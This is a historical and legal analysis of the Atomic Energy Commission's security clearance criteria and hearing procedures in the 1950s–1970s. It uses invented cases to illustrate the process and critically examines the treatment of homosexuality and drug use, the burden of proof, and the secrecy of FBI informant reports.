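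Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, attacked these predictions in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1955. Wulf uses his article to argue that the criteria were vague despite the AEC's attempt to be specific. They treated homosexuality as a risk because of blackmail but did not mention married adulterers, who might also be blackmailed. Nobody knew whether a chronic alcoholic with a perfect security record was a greater risk than a model citizen who often forgot to lock the safe. This is a serious objection to fixed categories, but it applies less to the AEC's final decisions, where an official could take a good security record into account.

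President Eisenhower brought similar tests to the whole federal workforce in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. An agency could employ someone only if this was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order covered:

- unreliable or untrustworthy behaviour;
- deliberate falsehoods and omissions;
- criminal, dishonest or immoral conduct, heavy drinking, drug addiction and "sexual perversion";
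- illness that might seriously impair judgment or reliability;
- facts suggesting that someone could exploit the person through pressure or coercion.

It also kept the political grounds of the earlier loyalty programme. After an amendment in October 1953, refusing to testify before a congressional committee on the ground of self-incrimination counted against a person too.

The AEC had already published most of this order's personal grounds in 1950, although Wulf describes the agency's security programme as based on the order. The order mainly added a general test of pressure or coercion and an item on refusing to testify. The 1950 list had mentioned pressure only in connection with relatives abroad. The order governed federal employment, so it applied directly to the AEC's own staff, while the Atomic Energy Act remained the basis for clearing contractor employees. When the Supreme Court limited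 the order to sensitive positions in 1956, AEC staff gained nothing, because the agency classed all its jobs as sensitive.

When considering illness in 1950, the AEC had looked for a legal finding, a commitment, or treatment without evidence of a cure. The order instead called for a competent medical opinion on whether an illness might cause a significant defect in judgment or reliability. The Code of Federal Regulations now contains almost the same test for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the AEC's successors. This test is fairer because it concerns how a condition affects a person's work rather than whether they once sought treatment.

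Judging loyalty and personal conduct together also caused problems outside the AEC. The Eisenhower administration announced that it had removed large numbers of "security risks" from government, implying that they were Communists, but a Senate committee found that only a small percentage had lost their jobs over loyalty. The Commission on Government Security, which Congress created in 1955, wanted agencies to treat personal failings as questions of suitability for a job, so that people who drank too much would not leave government with the same label as suspected spies. The AEC could not easily do this for contractor employees, because their suitability was their employer's concern.

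### Homosexuality

The AEC listed homosexuality as derogatory information in November 1950, more than two years before the executive order. The agency placed it in Category B, alongside dishonesty and abuse of trust. By the 1970s the item covered anyone who was homosexual or had engaged in homosexual conduct "without adequate evidence of rehabilitation". Wulf reports that it also extended to a spouse.

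Wulf, who worked as a security officer in the AEC's San Francisco office, describes the agency's standard procedure for handling homosexual conduct. An official interviewed the applicant about the extent of the conduct, when it had occurred, how long ago it had stopped, and the applicant's present attitude. If doubts remained, the AEC sent the applicant to a consultant psychiatrist, and an unresolved case could go to a Personnel Security Board. Officials gave more weight to current or likely future conduct than to an isolated act in the past. An applicant could therefore improve the odds of clearance by convincing an official that the conduct would not happen again, but one who was content to be homosexual had little to offer as "rehabilitation".

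Many applicants withdrew before the AEC reached a decision. If the case concerned an existing employee, the AEC reopened the file and investigated again, sometimes suspending access in the meantime. Some employees resigned before their cases were decided. Wulf believed that the officials she worked with saw withdrawal as an admission of guilt and as evidence that the person could not cope with pressure. That inference is poor, because an applicant might withdraw simply to avoid discussing their sex life with an investigator, a psychiatrist and a board.

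The AEC said it was concerned that someone might obtain classified information by threatening to expose a person's sexuality. That danger was real for people who hid their sexuality, and the policy made it worse because, if exposed, they could now lose their clearance as well as their reputation. The argument was much weaker for people whose family and employer already knew. The AEC could have asked in each case whether there was a secret to exploit, but when it judged rehabilitation, it considered whether the conduct had stopped.

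An AEC official at the Germantown headquarters declined to discuss recent decisions or general policy with Wulf, so she turned to court cases involving other agencies. In *Adams v. Laird* (1969), an electronics technician had lost a Defense Department clearance over homosexual acts. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, ruling that the government did not have to prove that he would misuse his access. Wulf saw a shift in a 1973 appeals case, *McKeand v. Laird*, which she read to mean that homosexuality alone might not justify refusing a clearance, although a fear of disclosure did. These cases show the legal limits within which the AEC worked, but not how often it cleared or refused homosexual applicants.

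### Drugs

The 1950 criteria listed drug addiction in the same item as alcohol but did not cover other drug use. The AEC changed this on 4 May 1967, when reports of marijuana use were becoming more common in investigations. Under the amended Category A, habitual use of a narcotic or hallucinogenic drug, without evidence of rehabilitation, created a presumption of risk. A new twelfth item in Category B covered any other use unless a doctor had prescribed or administered the drug.

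Officials normally sent a case of habitual drug use for review and possible consideration by a Personnel Security Board. If someone had tried marijuana a few times, a security screener looked at how much they had used, when and in what circumstances, and whether they intended to use it again. Further investigation or an informal interview might then settle the case without a board. Marijuana, which the AEC counted as a hallucinogen, was the drug that came up most often. Heroin almost never did, though a few former addicts applied while taking methadone, a synthetic narcotic for treating heroin addiction.

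The new wording was hard to apply to methadone patients. Category B exempted prescribed drugs, but the Category A item on habitual use did not. A patient who took methadone every day was using a narcotic habitually, but the treatment was also the best evidence of rehabilitation, so an official had to decide which mattered more.

AEC staff explained in a March 1967 paper that the agency wanted to identify conduct that might lead someone with access to secrets to lose self-control, not to punish drug users or discourage the public from using drugs. AEC officials also worried about blackmail and about the lack of research on the long-term effects of marijuana. Wulf thought this lack of evidence was probably the main ground for refusals and would remain a ground even if the courts moved towards legalisation.

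The blackmail argument depended partly on possession of marijuana still being a felony in most of the country, which gave users something to hide. Legalisation would have removed much of the threat. The concern about self-control would have remained, but it applied equally to alcohol. The AEC counted drinking against people only when it was habitual and excessive, yet it treated a single use of marijuana as a reason for further inquiry. It could defend the difference by pointing to the drug's uncertain effects, though uncertainty about long-term use was a weak reason to worry about someone who had tried it once.

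In January 1975 the AEC's clearance programme passed intact to a new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration. Wulf, writing in 1976, did not know whether changing social attitudes and looser laws in some states would alter the new agency's policies on sex and drugs.

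## What happened, step by step, when a clearance was questioned?

In September 1950 the AEC issued a regulation detailing the hearing and appeal it had offered employees since 1948. The regulation extended them to applicants and also covered consultants. Officials used this procedure, called administrative review, when an informal interview or further investigation could not settle doubts about a clearance. The AEC printed the regulation in its ninth semiannual report.

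An invented case shows how the steps fitted together. A chemist has worked for Union Carbide at Oak Ridge since 1947 and holds a Q clearance. Early in 1951 the FBI sends the AEC a report with two allegations. One is that in 1941 she belonged to a group that the Attorney General later listed as subversive. The other is that she still regularly visits a friend from those years who is a member of the Communist Party. Her case might run like this:

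| Date in 1951 | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | The Manager of Operations decides whether she keeps working | "Without undue delay" |
| 12 March | An AEC representative hands her the notification letter | None |
| 22 March | She files a written answer and says she will attend a hearing | 10 days after she receives the letter |
| 26 March | The manager appoints a board and sends her the names | "Forthwith" |
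| 28 March | She challenges one member | 72 hours after she receives the names |
| 2 April | The manager replaces that member | "Forthwith" |
| 9 April | The chairman notifies her of the time and place | At least 48 hours before the hearing |
| 11–12 April | The board hears the case | None |
| 27 April | The board sends its recommendation to the manager | "Least practicable delay" |
| 18 May | The manager recommends denial and notifies her | Immediate notice once the manager has made the recommendation |
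| 22 May | She asks for a review in Washington | 5 days after she receives the notice |
| 7 June | She files a brief | 20 days after she receives the notice |
| September | The General Manager decides | None |

Nearly all the fixed deadlines applied to the chemist. Officials had to give her at least 48 hours' notice of the hearing, but otherwise they only had to act promptly, and they decided what counted as prompt. In this calendar, her deadlines add up to less than five weeks of a six-month case.

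The early stages could also move too fast for her. If she took the full ten days to answer and the manager appointed a board at once, the hearing could open as soon as the 72 hours for challenges ran out. That would leave her 13 days to hire a lawyer and find people who remembered what she did in 1941. However, the regulation let the manager extend the ten days for a good reason, and the board was not supposed to cut short the time she needed to prepare.

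### Keeping the job in the meantime

The manager had to decide the chemist's work status before recommending anything about her clearance. The manager had to consult AEC staff and, because she worked for a contractor, representatives of Union Carbide. (For AEC employees in Washington, the Deputy General Manager made the decision.) The regulation did not list the possible outcomes or include guidance on choosing among them. The manager could let her continue her work, arrange for Union Carbide to move her to work that did not involve Restricted Data, or suspend her.

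The chemist could keep access to secrets while the clearance was in question because the 1946 Act barred access only until the AEC had determined that a person would not endanger security. The existing clearance was such a determination, and it stood until the General Manager revoked it. An applicant had no earlier clearance and had to wait.

The Defense Department's programme for contractors worked differently, at least by the mid-1960s. When the department sent someone a statement of the case against them, it automatically suspended a Secret or Top Secret clearance or reduced it to Confidential. An automatic rule treats everyone alike, so colleagues can infer less from a suspension. The AEC's approach could spare a chemist with a good answer several months away from her research, but it also made her position depend on how cautious the manager was and how much her employer wanted to keep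 her.

She had no say in the decision. The manager made it before she received the letter, so Union Carbide's representatives might discuss her future with the AEC without her knowing that anything was wrong. The regulation gave her no way to contest it. The decision applied "until further notice", and the manager could change it later, for example when recommending that she lose her clearance.

### The letter and the answer

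The manager or a representative had to deliver the notification letter in person. The letter gave the information that had raised the doubt, in as much detail as security allowed. It also stated the person's work status, explained their rights at the hearing and named an AEC official who could answer questions. A copy of the procedure came with it.

Specific allegations were easier to answer than vague ones. If the letter said only that she associated with Communists, the chemist would have to guess which of her acquaintances the AEC meant. If it named her friend and gave the dates of the visits, she could bring witnesses who knew them both. But a precise date and place could reveal who had talked to the FBI, so the AEC had a reason to leave out the details that would have helped her most.

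To get a hearing, she had to answer the allegations in writing and say that she would attend, both within the ten days. If she did neither, the AEC treated her as having given up the whole procedure, including the appeal, and the manager made a recommendation from the existing file, without a board. The rules did not provide for a board to consider a written answer without a personal appearance, an option the Defense Department's programme later offered. The AEC's 1950 rules were easier in one respect for someone who could not yet afford a lawyer, because the Defense Department required a sworn reply that admitted, denied or disclaimed knowledge of every allegation, and it could reject a general denial.

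If the board thought the letter of allegations left out something that needed examining, it could suggest that the manager amend the letter, even during the hearing. The chemist could then ask for an adjournment if she needed more time to respond to the new allegations. This was fairer than questioning her about matters nobody had mentioned, but she could not be sure when she filed her answer that she had seen the whole case against her.

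### Who sat on the board?

Once the chemist's answer arrived, the manager appointed a three-member Personnel Security Board and named one member chairman. Members could be AEC employees, contractors' employees or anyone else the manager considered qualified, and all of them needed a Q clearance. At least one had to be familiar with her general field of work, if the manager thought this feasible. The regulation did not require any member to be a lawyer. It described the members as "practical men of affairs" who should reason as they would when making a sound decision in their own lives.

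Three things disqualified a member:

- having already made up their mind about the case;
- having information that would make it embarrassing to give an impartial recommendation;
- bias or prejudice, whatever its source.

The chemist could challenge any member on such grounds, but the manager who had picked the member also ruled on the challenge. In the invented case, she objects to a Union Carbide supervisor who once blocked her promotion, and the manager agrees to replace him. Her argument would have been weaker if he had only worked for the same company, because the 1950 rules did not exclude a person's fellow employees. It was also hard to learn much about three strangers in 72 hours.

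The right to challenge board members could also protect the AEC, because an employee who let the 72 hours pass might find it harder to complain of bias afterwards. In the Oppenheimer decision (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954), Commissioner Joseph Campbell explained his vote against restoring the clearance and noted that Oppenheimer had been free to challenge the board's members before the hearings.

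Some managers put together a new board for each case. In 1950 the Santa Fe office, which supervised the weapons laboratories, instead set up two permanent panels, one in New Mexico and one in California. Their members came from science, law, education and business, and served as consultants. The office wanted an outside, objective view of its cases.

The permanent panels had two advantages. Members heard several cases and could compare them, and they were appointed before the office knew whose cases they would hear. A manager who appointed three people for one case already knew the allegations and might, even unintentionally, choose people likely to share the office's view of them. But a panel member who wanted to keep serving had some reason to please the office. A committee of New York City's bar association later reported that some temporary boards had also become permanent in practice,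 because managers at some sites kept appointing the same people.

Neither kind of board was independent of the manager, who had presented the allegations, decided whether the chemist could work, chosen her judges and ruled on her objections to them. If the board wanted a witness, more investigation or someone to help it run the hearing, it had to ask the manager. An AEC employee on the board might well work under the manager, and a contractor's employee worked for a firm that needed the AEC's goodwill. The consultants in New Mexico and California usually had careers elsewhere, so they were probably freer to disagree, although they too held clearances that the AEC could question.

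Two points count in the AEC's favour. It at least allowed private citizens to sit on its boards. In the federal government's programme for its own civilian employees, the boards of the 1950s consisted of government employees with other full-time duties. The Civil Service Commission kept a list of more than 1,800 of them, who needed no special qualifications and received no training. An AEC manager also had little need to pack a board, because he was free to reject its recommendation.

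### An inquiry and not a trial

The hearing was closed to everyone except the chemist, her lawyer if she had one, authorised AEC staff and people the board had admitted. The chemist could stay throughout. The chairman ruled on questions that came up, but if another member objected to a ruling, the board's three members voted on it. The chairman also had to stop the discussion from revealing Restricted Data to anyone not entitled to it, which might include the chemist's own lawyer.

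The Atomic Energy Commission called the proceeding "an inquiry and not a trial". Members had to make this clear to everyone present and avoid behaving like prosecutors. They could ask the chemist and the other witnesses any question likely to bring out relevant facts, but could not argue with her, her witnesses or her lawyer. Nobody could argue a case from the witness stand.

The board could take an active part in finding evidence. If the chemist said that a former roommate in Chicago could confirm she had never joined the group, the board could ask the manager in writing to investigate further and name the roommate as someone to contact. It could also ask the manager to bring in a witness it considered necessary. In a trial, someone who couldn't afford travel and detectives might have to go without such evidence.

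The same three people looked for the facts and judged them, which put the chemist at a disadvantage. They had read the FBI reports on her, which she could not see, and might come to the hearing with a theory about her. A defendant in a criminal trial can rely on rules about what the prosecution must prove and how. The chemist had fewer such protections because officially nobody was prosecuting her, although she might lose her career in nuclear research.

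The AEC made a full transcript of the hearing and would give the person under review a free copy if she asked. Staff first removed any Restricted Data and marked each deletion. The transcript was useful to her if the case went further, because the officials who read it had not met her and would decide largely from the written record.

### Findings and dissent

The members voted in private on whether to recommend clearance. They had to state whether each allegation in the notification letter was true or false and how much it mattered, and give their reasons. They then had to consider whether the facts together formed a pattern of conduct that the AEC's published criteria covered.

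Separate findings on each allegation made it harder to deny a clearance on the basis of a general bad impression. In the chemist's case, all three members find the first allegation false. Her name was on the group's mailing list because she had bought a ticket to a charity concert. They find the second allegation true, because she visits her Communist friend about once a month. Two members attach little importance to the visits. They believe her testimony that the two women mostly talk about their children, and recommend that she keep her clearance.

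The third member thinks the visits are too frequent to ignore and votes against her. A dissenting member had to record a recommendation and the reasons for it, and all three members signed the document that went to the manager, so anyone who read the file later could see that the board agreed on the facts and disagreed only about the risk.

The board's judgment of the chemist's honesty was probably the most valuable part of its report. The rules required members to consider how witnesses behaved while testifying, whether their accounts were likely, and what evidence was missing. Officials elsewhere could not fully judge the witnesses' behavior from the transcript.

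Evidence that turned up late went to the board if the board had not yet reported, and otherwise to the manager. Suppose that in May, after the board has reported, the chemist finds an old letter in which she turned down an invitation to join the group. She would have to show that the letter was relevant and that she was not to blame for missing it earlier. The manager would then decide whether to accept it and in what form.

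### The cost of losing her

The manager now reviewed the full record and made a separate recommendation. Before doing so, the manager had to collect all relevant data on how a denial would affect the atomic energy programme. The rules prohibited the AEC from showing this data to the chemist or her representative.

The requirement made sense because managers had to weigh the harm of losing someone under the criteria, and they could not do that without knowing how hard the person would be to replace. The information might show, for instance, that a separation process would fall six months behind without her. It might also be secret, and a laboratory director might speak more frankly about an employee who would not read the comments. But the regulation gave no reason for the ban, which covered all the data, including anything that was neither secret nor sensitive.

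This meant the chemist could not correct a mistake. If her section head reported that two colleagues could take over her work, she had no chance to reply that neither knew the process. The board also had to finish its work before the manager was required to collect the data. Its members were supposed to apply the same criteria, but they might have to guess at one of the factors they were weighing.

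An assessment of a person's value could count for or against them. In the Oppenheimer case, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the General Manager's assessment, which described Oppenheimer as "far from being indispensable" and concluded that the AEC should not restore his clearance.

### The appeal to Washington

In this case the manager sides with the dissenting member. The AEC had to notify the chemist immediately of a recommendation to deny clearance and give her the manager's findings, but it was not expressly required to give her the board's findings. She could therefore write her appeal without knowing that two of the three board members wanted her to keep her clearance.

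A company in a contract dispute with the AEC had a clearer right to an explanation than a person whose clearance was questioned. The AEC had a separate board for contract appeals, which also only made recommendations to the General Manager. If the General Manager agreed with the board, the company received the board's findings and conclusions.

The chemist had five days to ask for a review by the Personnel Security Review Board. If she asked in time, the entire record went through the Director of Security to the General Manager, who passed it to the Board. Otherwise, the manager would recommend closing the case and make the arrangements needed to end her employment. Her brief for the review was due 20 days after the manager's notice, so starting it late could leave her little time to write it.

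The Review Board worked mainly from the record. It could choose to take further testimony or hear arguments, but the chemist had no right to a second hearing. The manager at Oak Ridge had not chosen the board's members, and they had taken no part in the earlier decisions, so they could look at the case with more detachment.

A recommendation in the chemist's favour would not necessarily have ended the matter either. Even if the manager had backed her, the General Manager could have sent the case to the Review Board, after telling her and allowing her 20 days to submit a brief. This let Washington correct a lenient regional office, but someone who had persuaded both the local board and the manager might have to defend themselves again.

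### The final decision

Both boards only made recommendations, and the General Manager decided whether to grant the clearance. In 1951 this was Marion Boyer, who had taken up the post the previous November. He had to consider the whole record and everyone's recommendations, but he did not have to follow any of them. If the Review Board agreed with the two Oak Ridge members who believed the chemist, both boards would have recommended clearing her, and Boyer could still refuse.

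The best argument for this arrangement was that the Atomic Energy Act made the AEC responsible for deciding who saw Restricted Data. If a board of three consultants in New Mexico had cleared a spy, Congress would still have blamed the AEC. A single final decision-maker could also keep standards consistent between regions, since boards under different managers might judge the same conduct differently.

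The drawback was that the General Manager might never have met the chemist, yet after reading a transcript he could reject the view of her honesty held by the people who had watched her answer questions. The AEC could have limited this power, for example by letting him overrule a board on the degree of risk but not on whether a witness was telling the truth. It could also have given the appeal board the last word. By the mid-1960s the Defense Department's central review board made the final decision in most of the department's contractor cases.

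The AEC had to tell the chemist the result as soon as practicable, but the 1950 rules did not require the General Manager to give her reasons. He could also change the procedure whenever experience or circumstances made this desirable.

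## What evidence was allowed, and who had to prove what?

The AEC did not have to prove that a person was a security risk. Under its 1950 regulation, a Personnel Security Board could recommend clearance only if its members believed that granting it would not endanger the common defence and security. If they were "unable to find" this, including when they were still unsure at the end of a hearing, they had to recommend denial.

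The AEC had little freedom to choose a less strict test, because the 1946 Act required the same finding. In practice the person under review carried the burden of proof, although the regulation did not mention one and the AEC's description of the hearing as an inquiry suggested that neither side had it. The allegations needed much less support, since a "reasonable belief" that one was true was enough to raise a doubt under the published criteria.

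### One set of facts under three tests

President Truman's loyalty programme for federal employees began with a test that favoured the employee. Under his executive order of March 1947, an agency could refuse or dismiss someone for disloyalty only if the evidence as a whole gave reasonable grounds for believing that the person was disloyal. In April 1951 Truman changed the test so that a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty was enough, which meant that doubt counted against the employee, whereas in a criminal trial it favours the defendant.

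A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An unnamed FBI informant has reported that a metallurgist told a friend in 1944 that he would pass technical information to the Soviet Union if asked. The metallurgist denies it, and two colleagues testify that they never heard him say anything like that. The informant does not appear at the hearing. The people judging the case think the report is probably wrong, but they cannot explain why anyone would make it up.

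| Test | The question | Probable result for the metallurgist |
|---|---|---|
| Federal loyalty programme, 1947 | Are there reasonable grounds for believing that he is disloyal? | He keeps his job, because the report is probably wrong |
| Federal loyalty programme, 1951 | Is there a reasonable doubt about his loyalty? | He loses his job, because the unexplained report leaves a doubt |
| AEC, 1950 | Can the board find that clearing him will not endanger the common defence and security? | The board recommends denial, because it cannot rule the report out |

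Now suppose the informant admits confusing him with another man, but a bartender says that he gets drunk on Fridays and talks about his work. Nobody doubts his loyalty, so he passes both loyalty tests. The AEC board might still recommend denial, because it considered any danger to security, including carelessness.

Outcomes also depended on who applied the tests. A nervous agency might have dismissed the metallurgist under the 1947 test, and a confident AEC board might have cleared him. The wording mattered most when the people applying it were undecided.

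The armed services changed their test for contractors' employees twice. Young explains that in 1946 the War Department gave people access to its Secret and Top Secret data only after finding that their employment would not be inimical to the country's interests, a test close to the AEC's. From November 1949 the services refused clearance if there were reasonable grounds for believing that a person's actions or associations matched a list of criteria. In May 1953 they adopted a stricter rule, that a clearance had to be "clearly consistent" with national security. Under the 1949 rule, an engineer facing an accusation that nobody could confirm or dismiss probably had a better chance with the Air Force than with the AEC.

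The best argument for the AEC's test is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. The agency could reconsider if it refused an honest metallurgist, but it could not recover the secrets passed on by a spy it had cleared. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Thirty-fourth Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1953), someone who had lost a clearance could appeal later if re-employment was in question, although reconsideration might take a long time. This did little to help a specialist whose skills were useful only in secret work. The test also depended on people being able to answer the doubts about them, which the AEC's rules on evidence often made difficult.

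### What a board could hear

Boards could consider any spoken or written evidence that reasonable people would think helped to settle the issues. They admitted hearsay, which is evidence of what someone said outside the hearing, and gave it whatever weight they thought the circumstances justified. Courts exclude much hearsay because nobody can question the original speaker about it. Boards were also supposed to make every reasonable effort to get the best evidence available. If a board could get an organisation's membership list, for example, it was not supposed to rely on a neighbour's memory of who had belonged.

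These loose rules also helped people under review, because the regulation entitled them to the "utmost latitude" in presenting evidence. For example, an engineer accused of attending Communist meetings in Chicago could submit a letter from his former landlady there, so she didn't have to travel to Tennessee to testify. Someone without a lawyer could tell their story without worrying about technical objections.

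However, the board could usually find out more about hearsay in a person's favour than hearsay against them. The landlady had signed her letter, so the board could ask the manager to have someone interview her. A damaging statement in an FBI report might come from someone the report did not name.

Witnesses at clearance hearings could testify under oath, on affirmation or with neither, and the board decided how much that mattered. The board had to draw their attention to the federal laws on perjury and false statements. The AEC was stricter in contract disputes. Its board for contract appeals normally took all testimony under oath, and the parties could cross-examine every witness. People trying to keep a clearance had no guarantee that they could question everyone who testified against them. The AEC could argue that contract disputes rarely depended on confidential informants, but this did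 not explain why it made oaths optional for witnesses who did appear at clearance hearings.

People could testify in their own defence, and if they chose not to, the board could take their silence into account. A jury in a federal criminal trial may not hold a defendant's silence against them. The AEC's rule had some logic, because a board could hardly find that someone posed no danger if that person would not explain the facts. But people might stay silent for reasons that had nothing to do with security. A physicist might have been willing to discuss his own political past but not to name friends who had attended the same meetings. If he chose not to testify so that he would not have to name them, the board could still count his silence against him.

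### The report the person could not read

The board had to consider the FBI's reports, but the regulation prohibited showing them to the person under review or their representative. The ban covered the whole report, including any favourable statements, so the person had to rely on what the notification letter revealed.

Goudsmit, who had experience of the AEC's clearance procedures, said that security staff prepared these reports for a decision by marking favourable statements in blue in the margin and unfavourable ones in red. The colour could depend on the reader's opinions. He added that a security officer who wanted to speed up a case often had to act on information he suspected was wrong or irrelevant. Goudsmit thought such matters could be cleared up eventually. But the person under investigation could help clear up a statement marked in red only if the AEC told them about it.

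Secrecy also hid how the FBI had obtained its information. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not admit evidence that federal agents had obtained by wiretapping. The AEC's regulation did not exclude such evidence. In 1949 J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, acknowledged that the bureau tapped telephones in a few types of case, including espionage and sabotage, with the Attorney General's approval each time. He said it never did so when investigating the loyalty of federal employees.

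Hoover made this statement in a letter to the *Yale Law Journal* answering *Loyalty Among Government Employees* (1948), in which two Yale lawyers, Thomas Emerson and David Helfeld, attacked the federal loyalty programme. In *Reply by the Authors*, Emerson and Helfeld argued that his distinction did not hold, because loyalty investigations also looked for espionage and sabotage. They did not identify an AEC case that relied on a wiretap, but a person before an AEC board had no way to find out whether their own case did.

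### Questioning an accuser

If a board thought that an accuser had to be present, it asked the manager to arrange, "if possible", for that witness to appear and answer questions from both the board and the person under review. The manager had to make every effort to do so, but the regulation stated that confrontation might not be possible because a source was confidential "or for other reasons".

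The person could urge the board to make such a request but had no right to insist. If the accuser stayed away, the accusation remained in the record, and the regulation did not expressly require the board to give it less weight. The Defense Department added a requirement of this kind to its own programme in 1955. When its boards used confidential reports or testimony, they had to take into account that the person had been unable to question the source.

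Someone could win a hearing without meeting an accuser, as William Greene did in the military programme in January 1952. Greene was an executive of an engineering company, and his case later reached the Supreme Court. The government called no witnesses and relied on an investigation report he could not read. But the allegations in his letter were specific, which gave his witnesses much more to answer than a vaguer letter would have. They included visits to the Russian embassy, and senior colleagues testified that he had gone there on business. The board restored his clearance six days later.

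### Lawyers

The person could bring a lawyer of their own choice to the hearing. The regulation did not provide payment for one or require the AEC to appoint one, so people had to pay for a lawyer themselves or find someone willing to help. Whoever called a witness had to question that witness first, so a person without a lawyer had to do the questioning themselves. A machinist, for example, might have to question his own foreman and then answer the board's questions about himself.

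If the case was complicated or the board's members wanted assistance, the manager was supposed to appoint a professional, at the AEC's expense, to help them bring out all the facts. This assistant could not take part in the board's deliberations or give it an opinion on the merits. An assistant who followed these instructions might have brought out facts that favoured the machinist, but had no duty to advise him or prepare his case.

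Even an excellent lawyer saw only part of the evidence, because no representative could see FBI reports, with or without a clearance. A lawyer without a clearance also could not see or hear Restricted Data. This second limit did not matter in many cases, since a dispute about a brother's politics or a drinking habit involved no nuclear secrets. It mattered more when the person's explanation depended on details of their work.

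Suppose a bomb designer has to explain several private meetings with a foreign scientist in 1945, when they were working on a calculation that is still secret. The board can hear this explanation because its members hold Q clearances. But the designer cannot tell his uncleared lawyer what the calculation was for, so the lawyer cannot prepare him to testify about it or judge which witness would best confirm it. At the hearing, the chairman has to stop the testimony or send the lawyer out. If the lawyer leaves, the designer has to present the most important part of his defence alone.

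Clearing the lawyer would solve this problem, but it took time. An FBI investigation required about 45 days and $205, according to the Commission's minutes of March 1953. Since a hearing could open within two weeks of the notification letter, a lawyer who applied for clearance after taking the case would probably have needed a long postponement. The lawyer would also have had to accept an FBI investigation while challenging the FBI's report on the client. Oppenheimer's lawyers faced the same problem in 1954.

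### Help from colleagues and scientists' groups

Colleagues could help at no cost by testifying about the accused's honesty and habits, and by explaining why a visit or a letter was a normal part of scientific work. Testifying carried some risk for the witness. A chemist who described weekly dinners and long conversations to show that she knew the accused well might give the AEC evidence of her own close continuing association with the accused.

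Scientists' organisations worked mainly on the procedure. In February 1948, two months before the AEC adopted its interim hearings, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *Loyalty Procedures of the A.E.C* (Miller and Brown, 1948), a report with recommendations. That year the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, formed a committee on loyalty problems to inform and advise scientists whose clearances were in doubt.

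The protests were still growing at the end of 1954. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955) described alarm and resentment at that winter's meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Berkeley, where protests about security drew headlines away from the scientific sessions. Such pressure could encourage the government to change its rules, but it was less useful to people about to face a hearing, who needed a lawyer, witnesses and a clear account of the allegations.

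### The FBI's case for secrecy

The government had defended the secrecy of FBI reports long before the AEC held hearings. In April 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson refused to give some of them to the House Committee on Naval Affairs. He explained that people often gave the FBI information only after it promised not to name them. Exposure could embarrass them at work or among friends and, in extreme cases, endanger their lives. He argued that breaking these promises would make the FBI less effective in future.

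Jackson also feared that foreign intelligence services would benefit from learning whom the FBI suspected and what it knew about them. And he thought disclosure could be unjust to innocent people, because the reports contained suspicions and sometimes "the statements of malicious or misinformed people". He warned that even if a later report cleared someone, the correction would never catch up with the accusation.

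Truman relied on this letter in March 1948, when he ordered federal agencies to keep loyalty files confidential. Two years later a Senate subcommittee wanted the files of people Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of disloyalty. McGrath (1950), in *Statement of Attorney General J. Howard McGrath*, repeated Jackson's reasons and added that releasing the files would put the employees through a kind of double jeopardy. He also said releasing them would make the FBI's investigations extremely difficult, if not impossible.

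Some evidence suggested that sources would stop talking frankly if they could be named. In 1942 a government committee on investigations reported that informants often spoke frankly only if they stayed anonymous. The FBI would also have lost a source on many other people if the AEC had named an FBI informant inside the Communist Party at even one hearing.

But Jackson and McGrath were refusing requests from Congress. A closed AEC hearing, with one employee and perhaps a lawyer, was much less likely to spread an accusation or give foreign governments a list of suspects. The risk to informants remained, and might even have been greater, since the accused had the strongest motive to retaliate. However, once a board used the reports to decide someone's future, Jackson's concern about injustice became a reason to disclose them, because the accused needed a chance to identify any malicious statements.

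### The critics' reply

Emerson and Helfeld argued that FBI reports were highly subjective, because each agent decided whom to interview, what to ask, which leads to follow and how to write up the answers. These choices could substantially affect the result of a case. Hoover replied that agents reported all the information people gave them, but he also denied that they inevitably collected gossip and rumour. Emerson and Helfeld pointed out that these claims were inconsistent, because an agent who reported everything would also report the gossip. Hoover's better answer was that agents tried to trace rumours to their sources.

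One example was a November 1940 letter from Hoover telling the chairman of the National Labor Relations Board that an employee had "studied anthropology" and "visited Mexico City". Hoover said that the information had come from another respected government agency and that a later investigation had exonerated the employee. The exoneration shows that the system could correct itself, but it does not explain why the FBI considered these facts worth passing on.

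The two sides also disagreed about how often the FBI hid its sources. Emerson and Helfeld cited the 1942 committee, which had found that FBI reports generally identified informants only by symbols. Hoover said that the bureau withheld a witness's identity only if the witness insisted, and that it frequently sent signed statements to loyalty boards. If Hoover was right, the AEC could have shown people the signed statements and withheld only the statements of witnesses who had insisted on anonymity.

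A board also could not judge the motives of an informant whom it knew only by a symbol. It might not realise that the informant was a former business partner who had lost a lawsuit against the accused, or that two symbols stood for a husband and wife who had both heard the same rumour. The accused was often the person most likely to notice these things, but could not help because the informants' identities were secret. The board could ask for more investigation, but it had to suspect that something was wrong before it knew what to ask.

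Neither side had good data on anonymous informants. The 1942 finding does not show how many would have refused to talk without anonymity, and nobody outside the government could check how often informants had been mistaken. Emerson and Helfeld admitted that they could not comprehensively analyse the FBI's reports, which were secret. They relied on documents that had become public and on conversations with employees under investigation, and Hoover accused them of selecting excerpts that suited them.

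The FBI's argument was strong for undercover informants but much weaker for neighbours and colleagues, who usually risked only embarrassment or a quarrel. The AEC could have required confrontation with casual informants unless there was a specific reason against it. Its regulation instead let officials decide case by case, so they could give a spiteful neighbour the same protection as an undercover informant.

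### What happened to false information

At the General Advisory Committee's meeting on 24 March 1953, its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, asked what the AEC did when it found a mistake in a file, such as mistaken identity. Captain J. A. Waters, answering for the AEC's security staff, said the agency would report the problem to the FBI, which would check the facts and correct its own records. He said the false information would stay in the file, but the record would show the correction.

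Keeping a disproved accusation in the file could protect the person accused. If another investigator later heard the same story, the file would show that the FBI had already checked it and found it false. Without that record, the person might have had to disprove it again. But a hurried reader might notice the accusation and miss the correction, or suspect that the accusation was still partly true.

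The procedure Waters described also worked best for plain factual mistakes. If the FBI had confused two men with the same name, it could establish this from their records. Many allegations could not be checked this way. If an AEC board decided that an informant had misunderstood a joke about the Soviet Union, the FBI might see no error to correct, because the board's decision was a judgment about an ambiguous remark.

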